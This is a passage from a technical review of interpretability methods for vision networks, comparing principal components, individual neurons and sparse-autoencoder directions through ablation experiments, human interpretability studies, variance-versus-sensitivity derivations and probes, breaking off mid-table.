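Chen and Bonner (2026), in *Learning dynamics reveal the natural basis of visual representation*, compared principal components with individual neurons without removing either. They trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, fitted principal components to the activations of the finished network, and measured the activations from every earlier stage of training along those components. The components with the most variance were almost fully developed after one epoch (one pass through the training images). Components with less variance developed gradually, and some did not settle until the last epochs. Individual neurons did not divide clearly into those that developed early and those that developed late.

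The pattern remained when Chen and Bonner added a constraint that makes neurons with similar functions cluster in space. They conclude that principal components, rather than neurons, are the natural basis for studying how a network learns and represents visual information.

The finding fits earlier work in *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes* (2023), which tracked the principal components of a layer's weights rather than its activations. Training increased the variance along these components but hardly changed the neurons' positions relative to one another. In that analysis, learning mostly moved the population of neurons as a whole.

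The lack of order among neurons is weaker evidence than it may appear. A typical neuron's activity mixes many components, some that develop early and some that develop late, so the differences between neurons tend to average out. Random directions also mix the components and would probably show no clear order either. The experiment is good evidence that high-variance activity develops first, but it did not test whether the network's accuracy depends on that activity, which would require an ablation.

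### What people can recognise along a direction

Dey and colleagues tested whether people could interpret AlexNet's components and neurons, because a direction that matters to the network is of limited use in an explanation if nobody can tell what it represents. They picked points along each direction, from its lowest value to its highest, and found the real image patches whose activations were closest to each point. This gave a row of images that should change gradually from left to right, for example from smooth surfaces to striped ones.

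Dey and colleagues showed 22 participants two versions of each row, one in the correct order and one shuffled, and asked which changed coherently. Guessing would be right half the time. On average, participants did better with principal components than with neurons in every layer. The differences were largest in the second convolutional layer and the first two fully connected layers.

Some of that advantage may come from variance. The two ends of a row along a high-variance component are far apart in activation space, so their images may differ more and be easier to put in order. The test also measures only whether people can see a gradual change, such as pictures becoming greener, and not whether they know what the network does with it.

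An earlier paper, *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), was less favourable to principal components. It proved that they maximise a version of its completeness score, but only under strict conditions. Without those conditions, the directions that best reconstruct a layer's activations may not be the ones that best preserve the network's predictions. The paper also called the components' lack of human interpretability a major bottleneck. The user study doesn't refute this, because components can be easier to interpret than neurons but still hard to interpret.

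Neurons, in turn, are easier to interpret than random directions. *Network Dissection* (2017) counted the different visual concepts that matched individual channels in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on photographs of scenes. Randomly rotating the layer's 256 axes lowered the count by 80%, and larger rotations lowered it more than smaller ones. The order is the same for damage to accuracy. Removing neurons did more damage than removing random directions, and in most layers removing the top principal components did the most.

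#### Experiments with learned directions

Colin and colleagues ran larger human experiments, with 481 participants, on directions found by non-negative matrix factorisation. They began with 80 neurons in ResNet50 and 80 in VGG16. For each neuron, they took the 300 images that activated it most and fitted ten directions to the activations of the neuron's layer on those images. They then chose the direction that was most often the strongest of the ten. Choosing the direction most important for the network's output would have favoured the directions in the comparison, because they had not selected the neurons that way.

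In each trial, participants saw nine images that strongly activated a neuron or direction and nine that did not, then chose which of two new images belonged with the first group. In the first experiment, they could sometimes answer by category alone. If all the images in the second group showed monkeys, for example, a participant could pick the new image without a monkey without noticing what the neuron responded to. The second and third experiments therefore matched the categories of the two groups as far as possible. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

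| Experiment | Network | Neurons | Learned directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | ResNet50 | 78.8 | 83.5 |
| Second, categories matched | ResNet50 | 76.2 | 85.1 |
| Third, categories matched | VGG16 | 77.1 | 81.5 |

Participants did better with learned directions than with neurons in all three experiments. In both networks, their accuracy with directions rose with layer depth, while the trend for neurons was weaker and could have been chance. ResNet50's learned directions were easier to interpret than VGG16's, but the two networks' neurons did not differ significantly in how easy they were to interpret. This is probably because ResNet50's directions were spread over more neurons. Colin and colleagues caution that matching the categories only partly solved the problem it was meant to address.

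Sparse autoencoders gave a similar result in vision transformers. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, rated neurons and autoencoder directions without knowing which was which, and asked 16 people outside the field to do the same. Both groups found the directions easier to interpret than the neurons in every layer.

Such findings may depend on how researchers measure interpretability. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, compared several standard measures for sparse autoencoders trained on vision models. They added a test in which a language model describes what a direction responds to, and a language model then uses that description to predict how active the direction will be on other images. The standard measures did not agree with one another or with this test.

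### The effect of one learned direction on the class score

In the 2026 version of their paper, Colin and colleagues also estimated how much the network's output depends on the neurons and learned directions they showed to participants, using gradients instead of removing them. For the 300 images that activated each neuron or direction most, they multiplied its activity by the rate at which the class score changes with that activity. This is the same linear approximation used in the comparison of neurons with random directions, but applied to the class score instead of the loss.

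By this measure, neurons and learned directions in ResNet50 did not differ significantly in importance (average difference 0.0002, standard deviation 0.0018, 78 pairs, p = 0.36). In VGG16, the directions were slightly more important, by an average of 0.002 (p = 0.001). Colin and colleagues therefore claim only that the directions matter at least as much as neurons. A linear estimate can miss damage that appears only when all the activity is gone, so actually removing the neurons and directions could still reveal a difference.

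The estimate is not comparable with the AlexNet curves. It is based on the class score, which can fall without changing the predicted label, and it uses only the 300 images on which each neuron or direction is most active. A direction that is active on only a few hundred images could strongly affect the class score for those images but barely change accuracy over all 50,000.

### Removing sparse-autoencoder directions

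Kim and colleagues compared groups of sparse-autoencoder directions with groups of neurons in three vision transformers. For each image, they estimated which neurons or directions contributed most to the target class's score and selected the same number in each layer. They then either kept only the selected group or removed it, replacing the missing activity with its median over the dataset. They averaged the results over groups of different sizes and 1,500 ImageNet images. The table shows the target class's score on a scale where 0% is the score with everything removed and 100% is the intact network's score.

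| Group | Score left when only the group remains: ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP | Score lost when the group is removed: ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 24.9 | 24.7 | 25.0 | 81.0 | 82.6 | 87.7 |
| Selected neurons | 61.4 | 42.8 | 32.4 | 94.2 | 94.4 | 95.4 |
| Random directions from the autoencoder | 30.2 | 27.5 | 27.0 | 78.1 | 90.1 | 84.4 |
| Selected directions from the autoencoder | 94.1 | 85.1 | 82.3 | 99.6 | 99.8 | 99.7 |

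Removal barely distinguishes the two bases here. Removing the selected neurons lowered the score by at least 94%, so removing the selected directions could lower it only slightly more. Even removing random neurons lowered it by more than 80%, probably because damage in each layer adds to the damage from earlier layers.

Keeping only the selected group separates the bases much more clearly. In CLIP, the selected directions preserved 82.3% of the score and the selected neurons 32.4%. Random directions did only a few points better than random neurons, which helps rule out the explanation that almost any set of autoencoder directions would preserve the score.

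The selection method also made a large difference. Kim and colleagues chose the groups using gradients, which they corrected because gradients in vision transformers are noisy. The selected neurons in ViT preserved 61.4% of the score with the correction but only 26.3% without it, barely more than random neurons. Using the uncorrected gradients would have made ViT's neurons seem a much worse basis than they are.

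How the autoencoder was trained also affects how many directions an experimenter has to remove. *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained a linear classifier once to recognize human actions from a video model's autoencoder directions. The experimenters then set the directions with the largest weights to zero and measured the classifier's accuracy again.

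With a standard autoencoder, removing the top 50 directions lowered accuracy from 19.1% to 16.3%, while removing 50 random ones had almost no effect. With an autoencoder also trained to keep the same directions active from one frame to the next, removing only ten lowered accuracy from 20.2% to 10.9%. The video model was the same in both cases, so the difference comes from how each autoencoder divided up the model's activity. The test measures what the added classifier depends on rather than what the video model itself uses.

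#### Repeating a removal with another autoencoder

Two autoencoders trained on the same activations learn different directions if they start from different random weights. The effect of removing a direction may therefore depend on the autoencoder as well as the network. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this on DINOv2 and on SigLIP, a model trained to match images with text.

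Li trained five autoencoders for each of three combinations of model, layer and number of directions. Each direction in one autoencoder got a partner in another, chosen so that the paired directions were as closely aligned as possible overall. Li removed a direction, separately removed its partner, and compared the two changes in the model's output. If δ is the first change and δ′ the second, the error is

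(sum of ‖δ′ − δ‖²) / (sum of ‖δ‖²),

with both sums taken over the same images. Li counted a removal as reproduced if this error was at most 0.25. A second change that pointed the same way as the first but was half as large would just pass.

The partner reproduced the removal for 12% to 70% of pairs, depending on the combination. No partner did so when the second autoencoder's directions stayed random throughout training, or when Li shuffled the partners among trained directions. The matches are therefore far better than chance, but about 30% of pairs failed even in the best combination.

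Two directions can point almost the same way and still have different effects, because they may be active on different parts of an image. When an autoencoder direction is active, it adds an amount z times an arrow d to a patch's activations, and removing it subtracts that product. Let c be the cosine similarity between the two arrows, ρ the cosine similarity between their amounts over all patches, and r the overall size of the second set of amounts divided by that of the first. Expanding the square in the error formula, with zd and z′d′ in place of the changes in output, gives an error at the edited layer of

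1 + r² − 2rcρ.

If the amounts are equal in size (r = 1) and both similarities are 0.9, the error is 2 − 1.62 = 0.38. This is too large to pass, even though the arrows are only about 26 degrees apart. If both similarities are 0.95, the error is about 0.20.

This formula predicted whether a pair would pass the test at the model's output, and it was wrong for at most 1.3% of pairs in any combination. A rule that used only the directions, both those the autoencoder adds and those it uses to detect activity, was wrong for up to 3.4%. Li measured changes in the model's output rather than its accuracy, so a removal that failed the test might still have had a similar effect on a classifier's labels.

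The same activations always give the same principal components, apart from their signs, unless two components have equal variance. The directions a sparse autoencoder learns can depend on its random initialization, so the experimenter can train a second copy from a different starting point, remove the matching direction and check whether accuracy falls by a similar amount.

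## Telling distributed from localised encoding in the curves

Dey and colleagues attribute the advantage of principal components over neurons in AlexNet to its distributed representations. Their accuracy curves don't establish this, because neurons that duplicate one another can also make removing components more damaging than removing neurons.

### Curves that each encoding predicts

Suppose three different layers, each with 100 neurons, have to separate two equally common classes. Let s be +1 for every picture of one class and −1 for every picture of the other. The next layer adds up activations and predicts the class from the sign of the sum. Removing a neuron or component sets it to its mean, which is zero.

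- In the localised layer, neuron 1 has the activation s. The other 99 vary independently and by less, and the next layer ignores them.
- In the duplicated layer, every neuron has the activation s, and the next layer adds up all 100.
- In the distributed layer, every neuron's activation is s plus its own random noise, with a standard deviation of 5. The next layer again adds up all 100, and most of the noise cancels out.

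The table gives the accuracy in per cent.

| Layer | Intact | Highest-variance neuron removed | 50 random neurons removed | All but one random neuron removed | First principal component removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Localised | 100 | 50 | 75 | 50.5 | 50 |
| Duplicated | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Distributed | 97.7 | 97.7 | 92.1 | 57.9 | 50 |

In the localised layer, the first principal component is neuron 1, so removing either has the same effect. In the other two layers, removing one neuron does almost nothing, while removing the first component reduces accuracy to chance. A steep component curve with a flat neuron curve therefore counts against the localised layer, but it doesn't distinguish between the other two. The end of the neuron curve does. Of those two layers, only the duplicated layer can tell the classes apart with a single neuron, so its accuracy stays at 100% until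 the last neuron is removed.

The 75% for the localised layer is an average over many random orders. In any one order, accuracy at that point is 100% if neuron 1 is still in place and 50% if it has been removed. Averaging turns these sudden drops into a gradual slope, so it helps to plot the individual orders as well.

### The case for a distributed reading

Morcos and colleagues reason that accuracy falls faster as directions are removed if the network relies on a subspace with few dimensions, so a steep component curve is evidence of such reliance. If the important directions lay along a few high-variance neurons, removing those neurons would do similar damage. If removing them does much less damage, the important directions probably combine many neurons.

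The variance figures for AlexNet's first fully connected layer support this argument. A direction's variance can't exceed the total variance of the neurons it combines. It takes 2,782 neurons to match the variance of the top 42 components, so a component with an average share of that variance would have to combine about 66 of those neurons. Chen and Bonner found that components, unlike neurons, develop in a clear order during training, which also suggests that shared activity matters to the network.

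This is good evidence that the layer's main patterns of activity are spread over many neurons. It is weaker evidence that class information is spread out too, because that information might lie in neurons with little variance. Removing neurons from highest variance to lowest would reach those neurons late, so the neuron curve would start out flat even if class information were localised.

Some researchers use "distributed" for a different contrast. *From Edges to Depth* (2026) describes a test that removes one direction from a vision transformer's activations, the one a linear model uses to read depth, and compares the damage with that from removing ten random directions. If removing the depth direction does far more damage, the paper calls the signal concentrated rather than diffusely distributed. But a signal can be concentrated in one direction and still spread over all 768 neurons. The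 distributed layer above is an example, because its class information lies along a single diagonal.

### Equal numbers and equal variance

In AlexNet's first fully connected layer, the published figures imply that the 42 highest-variance neurons hold between about 1% and 38% of the variance, compared with 80% for the top 42 components. Part of the extra damage from removing components may come from removing more variance.

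Although removing equal numbers of components and neurons biases the comparison towards greater damage from components, matching the variance removed biases it towards greater damage from neurons. To match the variance, 2,782 of the 4,096 neurons are removed against 42 components, which deletes 66 times as many dimensions. Removing that many neurons also deletes their low-variance patterns, some of which may help to tell similar classes apart.

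Both comparisons are worth reporting, at equal numbers of components and neurons removed and at equal variance removed. If removing components lowers accuracy more only at equal numbers, the reason may be that it removes more variance. A larger drop at equal variance rules out that explanation. The same measurements can serve for both comparisons if they extend far enough.

An experimenter can also match the dose and the number of directions at once by removing only part of a component:

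a′ = a − α((a − m)·v)v,

where α runs from 0 (no removal) to 1 (complete removal). This moves the points by an average squared distance of α² times the variance along v. If a component has 66 times the variance of a neuron, an α of about 0.12 gives it the same dose as complete removal of the neuron. About 88% of the picture's deviation along the component remains, however, so this tests sensitivity to a small disturbance and not the loss of information. *From Edges to Depth* uses the same kind of scaling, with α increasing in steps of 0.1, to measure how damage grows with the dose.

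Even with the variance matched, the outcome depends on which directions the experimenter removes and what they measure. *Beyond the Training Cameras* (2026) reports an experiment on PixArt-α, a transformer that generates images. Two directions in its activations together represent the angle from which an object is seen. The experiment replaced activity in the plane they span with its mean, which eliminated about a third of the variance of each object's features. The average error in the angle decoded from the next block rose from 7° to 37°. Removing six other directions, with at least as much variance, left the decoded angle nearly as accurate as before.

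Removing the six control directions changed the model's noise prediction, which the model uses to produce the image, almost four times as much as removing the plane did, even though the plane mattered more for the angle. Which directions matter more therefore depends on the outcome measured, and accuracy on 1,000 classes is only one outcome an experimenter could choose.

#### Random rotations as a control

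Rotating all of a layer's axes at random gives a baseline for the neuron curve. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) notes that a rotated layer has the same discriminative power as the original, so any difference between the curves comes from which directions are removed. If the neuron curve matches the rotated curves, the experiment gives no evidence that the neuron axes are special. If the neuron curve falls earlier, information that the network's accuracy depends on is concentrated on those axes, as Zhou and colleagues found when they compared neurons with random directions.

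Random directions are a poor control for the amount of activity removed with a principal component. In the first fully connected layer, 42 random directions would hold about 1% of the variance on average. *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025), a study of text representations, reports that learned directions held 1.6% to 4.8% of the variance, while random ones averaged 0.05% to 0.26%. Removing a random direction may do little damage because it removes little activity. That study also removed a direction fitted to shuffled labels, which left performance largely unchanged. The best control for a component is another set of directions with similar variance and, where possible, the same number of dimensions.

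### Variance times sensitivity

For a layer that feeds directly into a score, a short derivation shows how dose and importance combine. Let the score be w·a plus a constant, where w lists the weight that the score gives to each neuron. Mean replacement along a direction v subtracts ((a − m)·v)v from the activations. Multiplying by w gives the change in score for one picture:

change = −(w·v)((a − m)·v).

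The first factor, w·v, is the same for every picture and measures how strongly the score depends on position along v. The second is the picture's deviation from the average along v. Its mean is zero, and the mean of its square is the variance along v. Therefore,

mean squared change = (w·v)² × variance along v.

The effect of a removal is sensitivity times variance, so ranking directions by variance alone ignores sensitivity. For a choice between two classes, w in the formula is the difference between their weights, because the label depends on which score is higher. In earlier layers, the gradient of the score can approximate w, though it differs between images.

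Suppose neuron A has a variance of 100 and has no effect on the score, while neuron B has a variance of 1 and alone determines the class. The two are uncorrelated, so each principal component lies along one neuron's axis.

| Direction removed | Share of variance | (w·v)² | Mean squared change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A, or first component | 99% | 0 | 0 |
| Neuron B, or second component | 1% | 1 | 1 |

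Removing the first component eliminates 99% of the variance but changes no predicted labels, while keeping only that component reduces accuracy to chance. The code is completely localised in neuron B, but an accuracy curve ordered by descending variance starts out flat in both bases.

The formula also shows how much of a component's effect comes from its dose. In the distributed layer of 100 neurons, each neuron has a variance of 26 and a sensitivity of 1, so removing it changes the score by a mean square of 26. The first component has a variance of 125 and a sensitivity of 100, for a mean square of 12,500, about 480 times as large. Variance accounts for a factor of 4.8 and sensitivity for a factor of 100. Most of the component's larger effect would therefore remain after correcting for the dose, because the score in this layer depends on all the neurons equally.

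Ranking by variance works when every direction has the same sensitivity. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) proves a related result for neurons. If the loss curves upwards equally for every neuron in a layer, ranking the neurons by variance gives the same order as ranking them by the estimated effect of mean replacement. Whether a real layer comes close to this condition has to be measured.

The AlexNet curves may be a poor guide to how distributed the encoding is, because Dey and colleagues sampled activations before the ReLU. A neuron that varies between −50 and −10 has a large variance at that point but outputs zero for every picture after the ReLU, so removing it changes nothing. *Variance-Based Pruning for Accelerating and Compressing Trained Networks* (2025) reports significantly worse results when neurons are chosen by their variance before the nonlinearity rather than after it, though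 its method removes the neurons with the least variance and replaces them with their means. If AlexNet has many high-variance neurons that the ReLU sets to zero, they would flatten the start of the neuron curve. The same activity could also distort the principal components, so repeating both rankings after the ReLU would be a useful check.

### High variance without high importance in transformers

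In *Variance Is Not Importance*, Salfati (2026) kept only the highest-variance principal components in blocks 3 to 8 of the language model GPT-2 and measured perplexity, which is how uncertain the model is about the next piece of text (lower is better).

| Components kept | Share of variance | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| All 768 | 100% | 47 |
| 256 | About 99.9% | 145 |
| 64 | About 99% | 524 |
| 8 | About 95% | 3,441 |

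In this experiment, keeping 95% of the variance preserved very little of the model's ability to predict text. Salfati did not remove the top eight components and keep the rest, so those components could still be necessary for prediction, even if they are not sufficient.

Salfati also compared the 128 highest-variance directions at one block of Mistral 7B, a larger language model, with the 128 that best predicted the activity of its last block. The two sets overlapped by 4%. Random sets of that size in a 4,096-dimensional space would overlap by about 3%, so variance gave almost no help in finding the predictive directions.

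Salfati's explanation of the GPT-2 result is less convincing. Like the derivation above, it treats importance as variance times sensitivity. Salfati found that sensitivity was about equal across all 768 dimensions and concluded that importance was spread broadly. But with equal sensitivity, importance would be as concentrated as variance, and eight components would preserve most of the importance.

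Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, offer a more likely explanation, which is that some transformers produce extremely large activations at a few positions. In a middle layer of GPT-2, the first principal component accounted for 96.7% of the variance over all tokens (the pieces of text a model processes), but only 3.9% when they excluded the first token of each text. Most of the variance that Salfati's eight components preserved probably separated first tokens from all the others, so it would be of little use for predicting the rest of each text.

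High-variance components are sometimes more informative than this. The convolutional networks in *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* kept their accuracy when they retained the same share of the variance.

#### DINOv2 with and without registers

Vision transformers can also have massive activations. Delisle and Tan measured the patch tokens in a middle layer of DINOv2 and found that the first principal component accounted for 96.2% of the variance. The longest activation vector was 57 times the median length. In the version trained with registers, the first component accounted for about 4% of the variance, and the longest vector was about 1.7 times the median length.

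A small fraction of the patches can create such a component. Suppose one patch in 100 has the value 100 along some direction and the rest have the value 0. The variance along that direction is 99. If all the other directions together have a variance of 4, this one accounts for 96% of the total, even though 99% of the patches have the same value along it.

In DINOv2 without registers, the top component holds 96% of the variance, so removing components in descending order takes away nearly all of it in the first step. Any drop in accuracy would show that the network needs its few extreme patches, or the difference between them and the others, but would be little evidence of how it encodes objects. In ascending order, the experimenter could remove 767 of the 768 components and still have 96% of the variance left. Comparing component and neuron removals at equal variance would mostly match them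 on how much they change the extreme patches.

With registers, the leading component no longer dominates, and the ranking of components by variance mainly reflects differences among ordinary patches. This makes the curve easier to interpret, but a direction with more variance does not necessarily affect accuracy more. Curves for the versions with and without registers are not directly comparable, even though the architectures are nearly the same. For a network without registers, an experimenter could refit the components without the extreme patches, or report the first component separately and give the others as shares of the remaining variance.

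In Delisle and Tan's work, a sparse autoencoder trained on the DINOv2 patches left only 1.3% of the total variance unexplained, but 34% of the variance outside the first component. When they redirected the output of 50 neurons into an added register, without retraining the network, the first component's share of the variance fell to 4%. The dominant direction in the layer therefore depended on a small set of neurons in that layer and earlier ones.

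Position in the image is another source of variance. *Suppressing Non-Semantic Noise in Masked Image Modeling Representations* (2026) examined vision transformers trained to fill in hidden parts of images. A significant share of the variance in several leading components encoded the patch's position. One of the paper's two tests for such components is whether their pattern of activity stays nearly the same from image to image. Removing one could lower accuracy because the network needs to know where patches are, so the drop wouldn't show that the component distinguishes classes.

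### What a retrained classifier can recover

Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, compared neurons with principal components in networks trained on ImageNet. They kept k random neurons from the layer just before the output and trained a new linear classifier on them for another set of images. They trained another classifier on that layer's top k principal components.

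In ResNet50, which has 2,048 neurons in this layer, the components did better when k was small. Once k exceeded about 20% of the layer, random neurons did nearly as well. A classifier trained on a random 20% of the neurons came within 5% of the full layer's accuracy on CIFAR-10. Different random choices gave very similar results, so the information was not confined to a few neurons.

The number of neurons the classifier needed depended on the task. Nanda and colleagues could discard about 90% of the layer's neurons and keep 90% of its full accuracy on CIFAR-10, but could discard only 20% for a dataset of 102 kinds of flower. The redundancy also shrank when they trained networks with a narrower layer. When the layer had only eight neurons, the classifier needed over 90% of them to get close to the layer's full accuracy.

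These results need not conflict with the AlexNet curves, because a new classifier can learn to use whatever information remains, while the original network keeps its old weights. Suppose two neurons are identical and the next layer uses only the first. Removing the first neuron reduces the original network's accuracy to chance, but a new classifier can use the second and lose no accuracy. Retraining measures the information available in the remaining neurons, while ablation without retraining measures what the existing network depends on.

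Waleffe and Rekatsinas (2020), in *Principal Component Networks*, also retrained their networks. They trained wide networks for a few epochs, reduced the layers to high-variance components, and continued training. VGG-19 had about 144 million parameters and reached 71.0% accuracy on ImageNet, while the reduced version had 27 million and reached 70.3%. This shows that a network can learn the task within the smaller space, but not that the original, fully trained network would have kept its accuracy without the other components.

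The new classifiers' results are evidence against a strictly localised code in ResNet50's last hidden layer. They don't show how much of the redundancy comes from near-duplicate neurons and how much from patterns that many neurons share. The classifiers did worse with few neurons, which suggests that single neurons carry only part of the information. They did better with random neurons than with the same number of random projections, each a random mixture of all the neurons, which is some evidence that the neuron axes are not arbitrary.

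### Activity and contribution

Activity can be spread across many neurons in a layer even when only a few of them affect the output. Melander and colleagues estimated each channel's contribution to ResNet-50's highest class score by increasing the activations in steps from a baseline to their real values and summing the score's responses. In every layer they examined, contributions were concentrated in fewer channels than activations were, and the concentration increased with depth.

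Variance measures only the activity, so the code can look distributed when many channels vary strongly, even if the network relies on only a few channels for the label "golden retriever".

Melander and colleagues found that few channels contributed strongly to any one image, but they needed more principal components to describe the class-averaged contributions than to describe the activations. This may be because different classes depend on different channels. Cumulative curves can hide such differences because they show accuracy averaged over all classes, with the same channels removed for every image.

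An extreme example is a layer of 1,000 neurons, each active for a different class. Each neuron set to zero lowers accuracy by about 0.1 percentage points, so the curve falls in a nearly straight line. Each class depends on a single neuron, but the gradual decline looks like that of a distributed code. Measuring accuracy separately for each class would show the difference.

Contributions can also cancel within a channel. In the early layers of ResNet-50, channels that strongly raised the class score at some positions in the image tended to lower it strongly at others. Removing such a channel removes both effects, so accuracy may change little even when the network uses the channel heavily. In deeper layers, the positive and negative contributions were less closely related.

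### Curve patterns and controls

| Pattern | Compatible readings | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Component curve steep, neuron curve flat | Distributed encoding, or duplicate neurons | Keep only a few neurons, without retraining |
| Components do more damage at equal numbers, but not at equal variance | Greater importance, or a larger dose | Remove other directions with the same variance and number |
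| Average neuron curve falls gradually | Distributed encoding, or different neurons for different classes | Plot individual random orders and accuracy by class |
| Both curves start flat in descending order of variance | Redundancy, or important directions with little variance | Rank by measured effect |
| Removing the first component of a vision transformer causes a collapse | Loss of class information, or disruption of extreme patches or position | Refit without extreme patches, and test whether the component varies between images |

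## Why a fall in accuracy is not yet an explanation

If removing a principal component from AlexNet lowers accuracy by ten points, while removing other directions with the same variance barely lowers it, the experimenter knows that the network depends on the component. The experimenter still doesn't know what the component does, whether it is enough by itself, or whether a network could have learned the task without it.

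### Damaged and intact networks

A removal experiment records the mistakes of the damaged network. Suppose a classifier starts labelling wolves as huskies after an experimenter removes a neuron. The mistakes would be the same whether the neuron responded to wolves, to the snow in many photographs of wolves, or to something else that lowers the score for huskies.

The damaged network may also have activations that never occurred in training, and these can do harm by themselves, as the zeroed registers in DINOv3 did. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that realistic replacement values don't fully solve this. Suppose the activations of two neurons for one class fill a disc of radius 1. Measured from the centre, one picture is at (1, 0) and another at (0, 1). Giving the second picture the first picture's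 value for neuron 1 moves it to (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc, even though each value is normal on its own. Grant and colleagues proved that some swap of this kind leaves the normal region for almost any shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the neuron axes.

Leaving the normal region can be harmless. Suppose the next layer multiplies its input a by a table of weights W, and the removal adds a displacement d to that input. If Wd = 0, then W(a + d) = Wa, and the later layers receive the same input as before. Grant and colleagues call a displacement "pernicious" if it switches on a route through the network that real inputs leave inactive, or changes behaviour that the experimenter isn't measuring. They stress that the harm depends on the claim being made. If the removal lowers accuracy by switching on an inactive route, it is still true that accuracy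 falls when the component is removed, but it may not be true that the network uses the component to recognise dogs.

Experimenters can reduce the problem by using better replacement values or by penalizing unnatural activations. When Grant and colleagues added such a penalty while training an intervention on a language model with seven billion parameters, the activations stayed closer to normal and the intervention worked as well as before.

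### Removing a set and keeping only that set

A fall in accuracy shows that the removed neurons or directions were necessary, given the rest of the network, but not that they would be sufficient for the task without the others in the layer. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos list this among the limits of removing single neurons. Testing sufficiency requires keeping the chosen neurons or directions and removing everything else in the layer.

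| Accuracy without the set | Accuracy with only the set | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Low | High | The set is enough, and the rest cannot replace it |
| Low | Low | The set is needed, but works only together with the rest |
| High | High | The set is enough, but so is the rest |
| High | Low | The set is neither needed nor enough |

One neuron of the exclusive-or pair belongs in the second row, and one of the duplicate neurons belongs in the third. The digit networks that Dixit and colleagues trained with a penalty on large weights are a real example of the first row, where the set is the 40 top-ranked neurons.

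Dey and colleagues removed AlexNet's components in two orders, highest first and lowest first. The highest-first curve shows accuracy without the top components, and the end of the lowest-first curve shows accuracy with only those components.

When a test keeps only some of a layer's components, a fall in accuracy is weaker evidence than steady accuracy. With only 42 of 4,096 components kept, the network may fail because the remaining activations are so unusual. Steady accuracy can also mislead in networks with skip connections, which carry activity around a layer. The kept components may look sufficient because the information bypassed them. AlexNet has no skip connections, so this problem doesn't affect its curves.

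### Information that can be read out

A probe, which is a linear classifier trained on some of a network's activations, can recognise a class from information the network itself doesn't use.

Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, compared probes with removal in AlexNet, VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101, all trained on ImageNet. For each class and layer they

1. sorted the neurons into 16 groups of equal size, by how much more they responded to the class than to other classes and by how active they were overall;
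2. trained a probe on each group to recognise the class;
3. set each group to zero in turn and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of classes.

Hayne and colleagues used 50 classes for AlexNet and eight for the other networks. Probes did best on two kinds of group: neurons that responded much more to the class than to others, and neurons that responded much less. But removing the neurons that responded less had no effect on the network's ability to identify the class. Removal did the most damage when the group was both selective for the class and highly active. Removing one such group from AlexNet's third convolutional layer lowered the rank of "bookcase" by nearly 300 places on pictures of bookcases. For the junco, a small bird, removing any group in any layer lowered the rank by at most 60 places. In ResNet101 and MobileNetV2, several other groups mattered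 as well. They found only a weak relationship between the neurons that probes picked out and those that the networks needed.

Setting neurons to zero may cause part of this mismatch. A neuron that is nearly inactive on pictures of bookcases is already close to zero there, so zeroing it barely changes its activity. Replacing its activity with its mean would make it more active than usual on those pictures and might reveal a dependence. Such a neuron could also help prevent the network from labelling other pictures "bookcase", which a score based only on bookcases would not measure. Zeroing also removes more activity from highly active neurons, which may be one reason removing them did the most damage. The experiment shows that even a good probe predicts the damage from zeroing poorly, but not that the network makes no use of everything else the probe can read.

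Probes are still useful for finding candidates to remove, because the neurons that mattered most were among the selective ones.

### What a network needed to learn

Removing a neuron damages a network whose training assumed that the neuron would be there. It can't show whether training had to produce such a neuron in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2021), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, tested this for class selectivity, the measure that Morcos and colleagues had found to be a poor guide to a neuron's importance. They trained new networks to minimise

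classification loss − α × average selectivity,

where a negative α penalises selective neurons and a positive α rewards them. They trained 20 networks for each setting.

In ResNet20 on CIFAR-10, cutting average selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 had no effect on test accuracy, and cutting it by a factor of about 20 changed accuracy by only 2%. In ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, a moderate penalty on selectivity reduced its average from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy at every strength tested, to about 25% at one of the stronger settings.

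The penalty applies only to single neurons, so the networks might have moved their selectivity to directions between the axes. Leavitt and Morcos checked this by searching each layer for the linear combinations of neurons with the highest selectivity. The highest selectivity they could find also fell as the penalty grew, so it had not simply moved to those directions. The exception was the last two convolutional layers, where the maximum hardly changed, perhaps because they are so close to the output, which has to separate the classes.

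These results are compatible with the removal experiments. The neuron that responds to beds still matters in the network that Zhou and colleagues trained on Places, even if another network could recognise bedrooms without one. Likewise, even if AlexNet depends on a few dominant principal components, other good image classifiers may not need them. Training networks with a penalty on dominant components could test this. Leavitt and Morcos studied only convolutional networks and small images, so their findings on selectivity may not hold for larger models.

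### Routes that are normally inactive

Removing a direction can change the output through neurons that do nothing in the intact network. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that copies a number x from its input to its output. Its three hidden neurons have the activations (x, 0, x), and its output is

0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x.

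Makelov and colleagues give an example with three neurons. Neuron 1 varies with the input but has no connection to the output. Neuron 2 has a strong connection to the output but is always zero. Only neuron 3 passes the input on to the output. The researchers replaced the activations' position along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines neurons 1 and 2, with its value for a different input x′. The output changed to x′, exactly as if they had changed neuron 3.

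Their experiment swaps activity between inputs, but removal has the same problem. The table shows what happens with zero replacement.

| Removed | Hidden activations | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (x, 0, x) | x |
| Neuron 1 | (0, 0, x) | x |
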